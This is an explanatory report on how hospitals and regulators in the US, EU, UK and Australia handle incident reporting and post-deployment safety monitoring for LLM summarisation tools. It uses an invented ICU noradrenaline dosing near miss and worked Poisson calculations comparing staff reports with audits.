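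Under Article 87 of the regulation, as adopted in 2017, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities. They have 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious deterioration, so a near miss can qualify. The regulation does not place this duty on hospitals, but it requires governments to encourage reports from health professionals and patients, and some countries' own laws go further.

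The EU AI Act adds other duties, but most of those relevant to a hospital don't apply yet. Its bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. If such a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An ICU using a product built on the model doesn't have to report to the AI Office.

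The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which the 2026 amendments postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, will add duties to report incidents. Article 73 will generally give providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Under Article 26, a hospital that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For AI already subject to the medical device rules, Article 73 will require an additional report only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and injuries will still be reported through the device system.

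The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The noradrenaline error wouldn't meet it even after the postponed rules take effect, because the doctor caught the error in time.

### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to report serious device incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of incident. The rules also cover events that might have led to serious harm. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. Clinicians anywhere in the UK can report voluntarily, usually through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

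NHS England's guidance on AI scribes treats products that use generative AI to summarise as likely medical devices. The summariser in the invented case works from charts rather than conversations, but the same reasoning could well apply to it. The software might therefore count as a medical device in England but not in the US.

The NHS in England also has a national system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, in which organisations record incidents that harmed patients or could have. They are expected to do this mainly under NHS contracts and policy, so the expectation doesn't depend on whether the software is a medical device. An English hospital would record the noradrenaline error there even if it fell outside the MHRA's remit.

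The UK has no separate duty to report AI incidents. In their plan for a systematic review, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) found that reports about AI devices went through the ordinary device channels. They also found that the MHRA publishes manufacturers' safety notices but no searchable collection of incident reports. A hospital that wants to know whether anyone else has reported a misplaced decimal point would have to ask the vendor or the regulator.

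### Australia

Since 21 March 2026, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), has required public, private and day hospitals to report certain device incidents. The legal definition of a device includes software. Hospitals must report when they suspect a device was involved, without waiting to prove that it caused the event.

The regulator describes three stages:

| From | What hospitals must report | Time limit |
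|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2026 | Deaths and serious injuries or deterioration involving high-risk devices | 10 days |
| 1 April 2028 | The same outcomes for medium-risk devices as well, plus near misses | 10 days for harm, 45 days for near misses |
| 1 April 2030 | Treatment for serious harm from these devices, in addition to the earlier categories | 45 days for treatment |

Lawyers disagree with part of this timetable. Williams, McKie and Cass argue in *New mandatory medical device reporting* (2026) that the legislation already requires hospitals to report near misses and treatment involving high-risk devices. The law firm Maddocks also describes the 2023 law as covering near misses. If Williams and colleagues are right, a hospital that follows the regulator's dates might be breaking the law.

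The disagreement probably doesn't affect the noradrenaline case. High-risk devices include pacemakers, artificial heart valves and tests that screen blood donors for HIV, and an overnight summariser is unlikely to be one of them, even if it counts as a device. From April 2028, the hospital would have to report a similar near miss if the summariser were a medium-risk device.

A hospital's chief executive must report medical device adverse events and faces a civil penalty of up to A$9,900 for failing to do so. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Mandatory reporting of medical device adverse events* links this duty to the national standards that hospitals must meet. Williams and colleagues add that chief executives needn't report an event that has already been reported to the head of the Commission or of a state health department.

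The sponsor of a device, the company legally responsible for supplying it in Australia, must report a serious public health threat within 48 hours and a death or serious deterioration within 10 days. It has 30 days to report an event that might cause such harm if it happened again, and 60 days for other reportable matters. The sponsor must report even if the hospital already has, so the regulator may receive two accounts of the same event.

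How the TGA handles a report depends on which system the hospital uses. Mandatory reports go into a database that the TGA searches for trends, and staff don't review them individually. Voluntary reports go to an older system, which the TGA recommends for urgent or unusual incidents. Staff assess each of these reports and normally share it with the sponsor. A voluntary report of a strange dose error on a single night is therefore more likely to lead to an investigation than a mandatory one.

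### The noradrenaline near miss in each jurisdiction

The table assumes that the doctor caught the error and nobody was injured. It covers reporting under device and AI rules and leaves out privacy law.

| Place | If the summariser isn't a device | If it is a device |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No duty on the hospital or the vendor | No duty on the hospital. The manufacturer reports within 30 days if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
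| European Union | No duty on the hospital or the vendor | The manufacturer reports within 15 days if the error might have led to serious harm. A hospital's duty depends on national law |
| Great Britain | No device duty, but NHS hospitals in England record the incident nationally | The manufacturer reports within 15 days on the same test. The hospital may report to the MHRA |
| Australia | No duty on the hospital or the vendor | The sponsor reports within 30 days if a repeat might cause serious harm. On the regulator's timetable, the hospital has no duty before April 2028 |

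The manufacturer can meet these deadlines only if it knows about the error. It might notice a faulty update by itself, but it can't see when a doctor checks a model's draft against an infusion pump and finds a mismatch. In most of these cases, the manufacturer's legal duty begins only when a hospital tells it about the error, which the law doesn't require the hospital to do.

If the doctor had used a general chatbot on a personal phone, medical device rules would probably not require anyone to report the exchange in any of the four places. The company behind the chatbot might accept user feedback, but clicking a thumbs-down button doesn't start a safety investigation. The hospital could still report the exchange to a patient safety organization (PSO) or ECRI in the US, or record it in the national NHS system in England.

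A hospital can avoid some of this uncertainty when it buys a tool. The contract could require the vendor to state the product's device status in each country, name a contact for safety reports and tell the hospital about serious faults at other sites. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI similarly recommend clear feedback channels between hospitals and vendors.

### Whether reporting should be voluntary

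The case for voluntary reporting is that people are more candid when a report can't bring them a penalty or bad publicity. It can also be quicker, because a hospital can describe a near miss before anyone has decided whether the software counts as a medical device. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) add that voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn from one another while avoiding regulation that might stifle innovation. Their argument is partly about industrial policy, and it doesn't show that voluntary reporting catches more errors. CHAI has developed its advice with technology companies as well as hospitals and patient groups.

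If reporting is voluntary, many hospitals won't do it. Those that do probably have better safety teams, so a lack of reports from the others could be mistaken for a lack of errors. Australia relied on voluntary reports from hospitals until 2026. According to the TGA, only 7.6% of device reports in the year to mid-2024 came from hospitals, clinicians, patients and other sources outside the industry, although hospital staff are often the first to see an event.

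That 7.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because manufacturers had a duty to report and may have learned of many events from hospitals. Williams and colleagues cite the regulator's more worrying estimate that it may receive only 5% of reportable device events, but they don't explain how the regulator reached that figure.

Supporters of mandatory reporting want more complete figures and someone to hold accountable when a hospital doesn't report. A common legal definition would also make reports from different hospitals easier to compare. Australia's penalties make a named executive responsible, who, unlike a junior doctor, can pay for the staff and software that reporting needs.

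A legal duty to report errors doesn't help staff notice them. US hospitals have long had to report deaths and serious injuries from devices, yet Kale and colleagues still describe reporting as inadequate. People fail to connect harm with a device, don't know how to report it or work in places where nobody reports. Kale and colleagues expected reports of indirect harm from AI to be especially scarce. The Veterans Health Administration's incident system could also miss a chatbot's role, since staff could report an outcome without mentioning AI.

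Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee comparable data either. Kale and colleagues found that Australia's public database had no search terms for AI, so they planned to search for "software" and sort the results by hand. Two hospitals could comply fully with the law and still describe the same LLM error so differently that nobody would connect the two reports. Penalties may also encourage hospitals to report only what the law requires and to have lawyers remove details an investigator needs.

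Much of the disagreement comes from confusing "mandatory" with "public". A law could require hospitals to report incidents and still keep the reports confidential, and a voluntary report can be public. A duty to report determines how many reports arrive, but confidentiality probably has more effect on how frank they are.

The volume of reports is a good reason to treat injuries and near misses differently. If 1 summary in 100 contained a serious error, a 12-bed unit would have about 44 such summaries a year. A thousand such units would have about 44,000, nearly all of them near misses if staff check the drafts. A regulator with a small AI team couldn't investigate them all.

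It would be reasonable to require hospitals to report any death or serious injury in which AI-written text may have played a part, whether or not the software is a medical device, and to make reporting of near misses voluntary. Nobody has tested this division. Near-miss reports could go in confidence to an independent body that can question the reporter. The Australian standard of reasonable suspicion would suit the mandatory reports, because hospitals often won't know the cause within 10 days.

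## Using reports to monitor safety

The hospital knows from the report on the noradrenaline error that its summary tool once wrote 1.5 instead of 0.15, but it can't tell from one report whether such errors are becoming more common. To find out, it has to count reports over time and compare the count with how much staff used the tool. The hospital is looking for a signal, a pattern in reports or audits that suggests a new or growing problem and calls for investigation.

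### From one report to a signal

The patient safety team could work through six steps. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested them on LLM reports from an ICU.

1. Group the reports by tool, software version and type of error.
2. Divide each count by a denominator, the number of times staff used the tool.
3. Compare the rate with a baseline, such as the rate under the previous version.
4. Investigate whether the tool caused the difference.
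5. Act on the cause, and pause the tool in the meantime if the error is dangerous.
6. Measure the same rate again to check that the action worked.

Suppose that two other wards report tenfold errors in insulin and heparin soon after the noradrenaline case. The three mistakes look isolated if the reports are grouped by drug, but grouping them by type of error shows that each is a misplaced decimal point. Suppose also that all three occurred in the 3,000 summaries written since an update, and that there was only one such report from the 18,000 summaries written by the old version. The new version wrote a seventh of all the summaries. If it were no worse than the old one, there would be about a 1% chance of it accounting for at least three of the four reports.

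That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the update caused the errors. Staff on the other wards may have heard about the noradrenaline case and started checking decimal points. The team should compare the drafts with the text the model received and rerun the saved records on both versions.

Dividing reports into more groups produces more false alarms. If the team tracks 20 groups, and each has a 3% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there will be at least one false alarm in about 46% of months. A single severe error, such as a tenfold overdose in a draft, justifies an investigation without any statistical analysis.

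Sorting reports by hand takes time, and an LLM might help. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration, cites a study in which an LLM classified 9,357 safety reports with high agreement. The study was exploratory, and no hospital was relying on the results.

### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embi coined the word "algorithmovigilance" around 2020 for the ongoing monitoring of clinical algorithms after deployment. The idea is modelled on the monitoring of medicines.

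Drug regulators keep monitoring a medicine after approval because trials are too small to reveal every side effect. Balendran and colleagues note that these trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in a trial with 3,000 participants. After approval, companies must periodically update the safety evidence, and the information supplied with the drug lists side effects by frequency, from "very common" (at least 1 in 10) to "very rare" (under 1 in 10,000).

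Balendran and colleagues want similar documents for medical AI that list known errors by seriousness and frequency. A serious error that appeared in 2% of a summary tool's drafts would be listed as "common". To work out that frequency, a hospital would need to know how many drafts the tool had written.

The comparison with medicines is weaker in three respects:

- **Versions change.** A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. When a vendor updates an LLM, reports about the old version may no longer apply. If updates arrive every month, the hospital may never collect enough reports about any one version.
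- **Exposure is poorly counted.** Regulators can estimate how many people take a drug from sales and prescriptions. A hospital can count the uses of its own summary tool from the logs, often more exactly, but it can't count what staff type into chatbots on their phones. The Veterans Health Administration couldn't measure clinical use even of chatbots it had supplied.
- **One fault can affect every user at once.** Most side effects depend partly on the patient, so cases appear gradually. A faulty software update can put the same error into drafts at hundreds of hospitals overnight. A contaminated batch of a drug is the closest equivalent, but it reaches only the patients who receive that batch.

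Software has some advantages too. A hospital can test a new version on old records before anyone relies on it, and a vendor can reverse a bad update for every customer at once. The Joint Commission and CHAI note that an update may call for an unplanned performance check, and they advise hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative tools.

According to a 2026 column in Clinical Leader, earlier proposals for algorithmovigilance have "largely remained conceptual". Vanderbilt, however, has built a monitoring platform. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that the university has made the software open source and is forming a network of health systems to use and refine it.

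### A worked example

In an invented example, a large unit produces 200 AI summaries a day, and 2% of them contain a serious error. That makes 4 errors a day, or 120 in 30 days. Staff notice 30% of the errors (36) and report 10% of those they notice, so the safety team expects 3.6 reports a month. An update then doubles the error rate to 4%, which raises the expected number of reports to 7.2 a month.

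The team needs an alarm, a number of reports at which it will always investigate. The actual count varies by chance, and the Poisson distribution describes this variation for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If the team expects λ reports, the probability of exactly *k* is:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! is 1). With λ = 3.6, the probability of no reports is 2.7%, of one report 9.8%, and of two 17.7%. The probabilities for zero to seven reports add up to 96.9%, so an alarm set at 8 reports will sound falsely in 3.1% of months. If the rate doubles to λ = 7.2, the same sum is 56.9%, so the alarm will sound in only 43% of months.

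The unit could also audit 20 randomly chosen summaries a day, or 600 a month. If the auditor finds every serious error, the expected count is 12 a month before the update and 24 after it. The formula gives these results for an alarm set at 19:

| | Staff reports | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count before the update | 3.6 | 12 |
| Expected count after the update | 7.2 | 24 |
| Alarm set at | 8 | 19 |
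| Months with a false alarm | 3% | 4% |
| Chance of catching the doubling in a month | 43% | 87% |

The audit does better because it counts more errors. When the expected count is small, even double that number could often have occurred by chance, but chance is unlikely to produce 24 errors when 12 are expected. After three months, the alarm based on reports would still have missed the doubling about 18% of the time, and the audit about 0.2% of the time.

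The same method can test whether a fix worked. Suppose the vendor tries to fix the fault and the team waits a month. If the fix worked, there is a 58% chance that the audit will find 12 errors or fewer. If it failed, the chance is about 0.5%, so a count that low is strong evidence that the fix worked. Reports are much less informative, because the chance of receiving three or fewer in a month is 52% if the fix worked and 7% if it didn't.

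These calculations assume that errors occur independently, which isn't always true. A mistyped dose in one patient's notes could reappear in his summary ten nights in a row. If the team counts this as ten errors, its totals will vary more than the formula predicts and false alarms will be more frequent. Counting each distinct fault once would reduce the problem, though the team should also record how many drafts each one affected.

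### If staff report less

The number of reports depends on how many errors the tool makes and how willing staff are to report them. The next table keeps the alarm at 8 and the share of errors that staff notice at 30%.

| Serious errors | Share of noticed errors that staff report | Expected reports in 30 days | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of summaries | 10% | 3.6 | 3% |
| 4% | 10% | 7.2 | 43% |
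| 4% | 5% | 3.6 | 3% |
| 2% | 5% | 1.8 | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 20% | 7.2 | 43% |

If the share of errors reported halves when the error rate doubles, the expected number of reports stays at 3.6 and the team cannot see the change. If a training session doubles that share, the alarm may sound even though the tool is no worse. Dividing by the number of summaries doesn't solve this problem, because that number is 6,000 a month in every row.

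Lowering the alarm threshold helps a little. If staff have always reported only 5% of the errors they notice, the team could set the threshold at 5 reports a month. The alarm would then sound falsely in about 4% of months and catch a doubling of errors in about 29% of the months when one had occurred. Nobody knows what share of the LLM errors noticed in an ICU is reported. Staff in the Italian ICUs that Capuzzo and colleagues studied reported fewer than half of the events that observers recorded, even when encouraged to report.

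A rate based on reports also makes the tool look much safer than it is. The 3.6 reports from 6,000 summaries give a rate of 0.06%, but the true rate of serious errors is 2%. The hospital shouldn't publish the 0.06% as the tool's error rate or use it to compare two products.

### What reports find and what audits find

In the example, the audit covers a tenth of all summaries, while staff report 3% of all serious errors. The audit is therefore better for estimating how often ordinary errors occur. If staff report more than a tenth of a particular kind of error, reports yield more cases of it than the audit does.

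Reports are likely to reveal rare but startling errors more often than the audit does. Suppose 1 summary in 3,000 contains another patient's test results, or two a month. The audit would find one about every five months. If half of these errors alarm someone enough to file a report, the safety team would receive one report a month.

Reports are better than audits at revealing new kinds of error. For example, a summary might describe a family meeting that never happened. An auditor with a checklist of doses, allergies and culture results may not look for this, but a doctor who was on the ward that day would know at once. The doctor can also supply clinical context that the auditor lacks. A hospital could add each new kind of error that staff report to the audit checklist and then measure how common it is.

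The example assumes that an auditor finds every error, which is optimistic. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, the 15 surgeons agreed only moderately on most measures, and for completeness the margin of uncertainty extended into the poor range. If the auditor found 70% of the errors, the expected monthly counts would be 8.4 normally and 16.8 after the error rate doubled. An alarm at 14 would sound falsely in about 5% of months and catch the doubling in about 79%, which is still far better than relying on reports.

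Auditing takes a lot of staff time, though. Checking 20 summaries a day at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, or 50 hours a month. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring, and that no off-the-shelf tools yet do it continuously.

Another LLM could do some of the checking. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding (2025)*, a clinical expert reviewed a sample of an LLM judge's findings and agreed with about 97% of its hallucination flags. The judge assessed models' written reasoning about clinical text, not ICU summaries. The figure also doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed, and the judges that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on omissions.

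An automated checker that misses a constant share of errors can still detect a rise in them, but it may mislead after an update that changes the kind of errors the model makes. For example, if the new version invents fewer facts but leaves out more positive blood cultures, the checker might record an improvement while the summaries become more dangerous. A clinician should therefore keep auditing a smaller sample by hand, particularly after an update.

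Small units also produce too few summaries to monitor safety reliably on their own. The 12-bed ICU in the invented case produces 360 overnight summaries a month, so at the same rates the safety team would expect about one report every four and a half months. Even if someone audited every summary, an alarm with a 3% false-alarm rate would catch a doubling in only 68% of months. The ICU needs to pool its counts with other units that use the same version, but it should also track its own results separately, because a fault in how the software reads infusion pumps might affect only intensive care.

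### What databases of AI device reports contain

Regulators already collect reports about AI devices, and researchers have examined whether those reports reveal unsafe products. Few, if any, of the devices resemble an LLM that summarises ICU charts, but the reports have many of the same weaknesses as reports about such an LLM.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied MAUDE, the FDA's main database of device reports. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%).

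The database doesn't record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate or tell from the counts whether these two products were the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. A product with few reports can also have a serious fault. They describe a patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, in both of which the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

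The database is just as unclear about causes. It lists two of the 943 events as deaths, but neither report indicated that the device was responsible. Another report classed a missed heart problem as an injury, although the manufacturer later traced the miss to a human analyst's mistake. A hospital would have the same difficulty identifying a cause if a nurse set a noradrenaline pump from a model's incorrect draft, since the model, the nurse and the unit's procedure would all have contributed.

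None of the 943 entries gave the location of the event. In 73%, it was unclear whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date, compared with 43% and about 22% for medical devices in general. Without a date, an investigator can't tell whether an error occurred before or after an update.

Babic and colleagues also point out that some faults can't be seen in any single report. They imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The prediction could be reasonable for any one patient, and the fault shows only across the whole group. A summary tool could similarly omit blood cultures more often for patients with long records, and no one could detect the pattern from a single draft.

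Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses are probably much more common than injuries, so most seem never to reach the database.

Recalls provide another test of incident reporting. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. They found no entry for 22 of the recalled devices in either MAUDE or the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

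Recalls were more common among devices with entries in both sources (8 of 16) than among devices with no entries (22 of 826). However, manufacturers issue safety notices to announce corrections, so a notice and a recall may describe the same decision. Matching records by product and company name could also have missed some entries. The results support investigating a device that has reports, but not assuming that a device without reports is safe.

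Searching across countries is harder still. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulatory databases and found that most didn't label devices as AI. Approvals, incidents and recalls were often in separate systems that used different terms. They tried to sort incident reports with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough. They compare monitoring safety under these conditions to driving in fog, when a driver can avoid a truck but can't see smaller objects.

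### Hospitals that monitor their own language models

A hospital can avoid some of these problems because it has the logs, the charts and access to the staff. The most detailed account is *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), which describes the first months of ChatEHR, a system that Stanford clinicians use to ask an LLM about a patient's record. ChatEHR serves the whole hospital, so the results aren't specific to intensive care.

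ChatEHR logs every session, which gives the hospital a denominator for calculating rates. From 9 September to 1 December 2025, users held 16,427 conversations, in which the model produced 23,633 responses. A 10% sample of the conversations contained 719 summaries. Software broke each summary into separate statements and compared them with the patient's record. On average, a summary contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it.

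Only about 30% of the responses were summaries, so dividing the errors in summaries by all responses would make the error rate look less than a third as high as it is. The method checks only what a summary contains, so it can't find omissions. The averages also don't distinguish a wrong infusion rate from a trivial mistake about a date.

User feedback was more favourable. About 5% of users rated responses, and 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Yet half of the sampled summaries contained at least two unsupported or contradicted statements. Many of these errors may not have mattered to the user, and some users may have given a thumbs-up without noticing a mistake.

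A sample from the July 2025 pilot averaged 2.49 such statements per summary, compared with 2.33 after the wider launch. This small fall doesn't show that the tool improved, because far more people were using it by then and probably asked different questions.

Stanford monitors its automated tasks, such as screening patients for transfer, with a fixed set of records and answers that clinicians have checked. The team reruns this test whenever a supplier updates or retires a model. It also extracts some of the same patients' data again and compares the result with the original. This comparison could catch an error like the misplaced decimal point if it arose before the data reached the model.

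*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework for this monitoring. A monitoring plan covers whether the system is running properly, whether its output is accurate and whether it still benefits patients and staff. For each measure, the plan states who is responsible, when the next review is due and what to do if the result changes. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals with few resources may struggle with the cost.

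Other hospitals have published smaller audits. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot in which reviewers checked 356 notes written by AI scribes. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. A hospital could use such a figure as a baseline, but it would need to repeat the audit in the same way to detect a change.

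Monitoring can also reveal how people use a tool. Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England piloted live monitoring of radiology AI (not an LLM application) and found more automation bias at one site than elsewhere, so it could direct training to that site. Even in radiology, most deployed systems lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026).

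### When the number of reports falls

The number of reports may fall each month because the tool is getting safer, or because staff have grown tired of reporting, become used to the errors or stopped using the tool. A manager who looks only at the number of reports may mistake these changes in staff behaviour for an improvement in safety.

Fatigue could plausibly explain a fall in reports. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications were repeated, and became less responsive to AI prompts over a series of colonoscopies. Those studies measured responses to alerts, though, and nobody seems to have measured how reporting of LLM errors changes over time. The fall could also be due to chance. In the worked example, about 13% of months would have one report or none even if neither the tool nor the staff changed.

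In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 comments from clinicians about an AI scribe over three months. Several of them work for Canvas Medical, which makes the scribe. Error reports fell from 79% of the comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The team attributes these changes to repairs. For example, after the scribe confused a patient with a family member, they rewrote its instructions and changed the speech-recognition software, and complaints about such mix-ups declined.

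Complaints fell for the particular problems that had been repaired, which makes fatigue a less likely explanation, because tired users would probably stop reporting every kind of problem. But the percentages are shares of comments, not of notes, so if satisfied users started commenting more, the share of error reports would fall even if the scribe made as many errors as before. Frustrated users may also have stopped using the tool.

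The company's own experiments give little support to its explanation that rewriting the instructions was the main reason the scribe improved. The company tested seven versions of the scribe on 823 cases against criteria that clinicians had written. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% when the company changed the instructions and the structure of the output, and rose to about 95% only when it switched to newer underlying models.

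A hospital can investigate a fall in reports by comparing it with other data it already collects:

| What else happened | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The audit also found a lower error rate | The tool improved |
| The audit rate and the number of summaries stayed the same | Staff are noticing or reporting fewer errors |
| The number of summaries fell by a similar proportion | Staff are using the tool less |
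| Reports of falls and drug errors fell too | Staff are reporting less of everything |

If the audit rate hasn't changed, the hospital still needs to know whether staff have stopped noticing errors or only stopped reporting them. When staff edit the drafts, an auditor can compare each draft with the signed version. If staff corrected a wrong dose but filed no report, an easier form or better feedback might help. If the wrong dose is still in the signed version, staff are probably no longer checking the drafts properly, which is a more urgent problem than missing reports.
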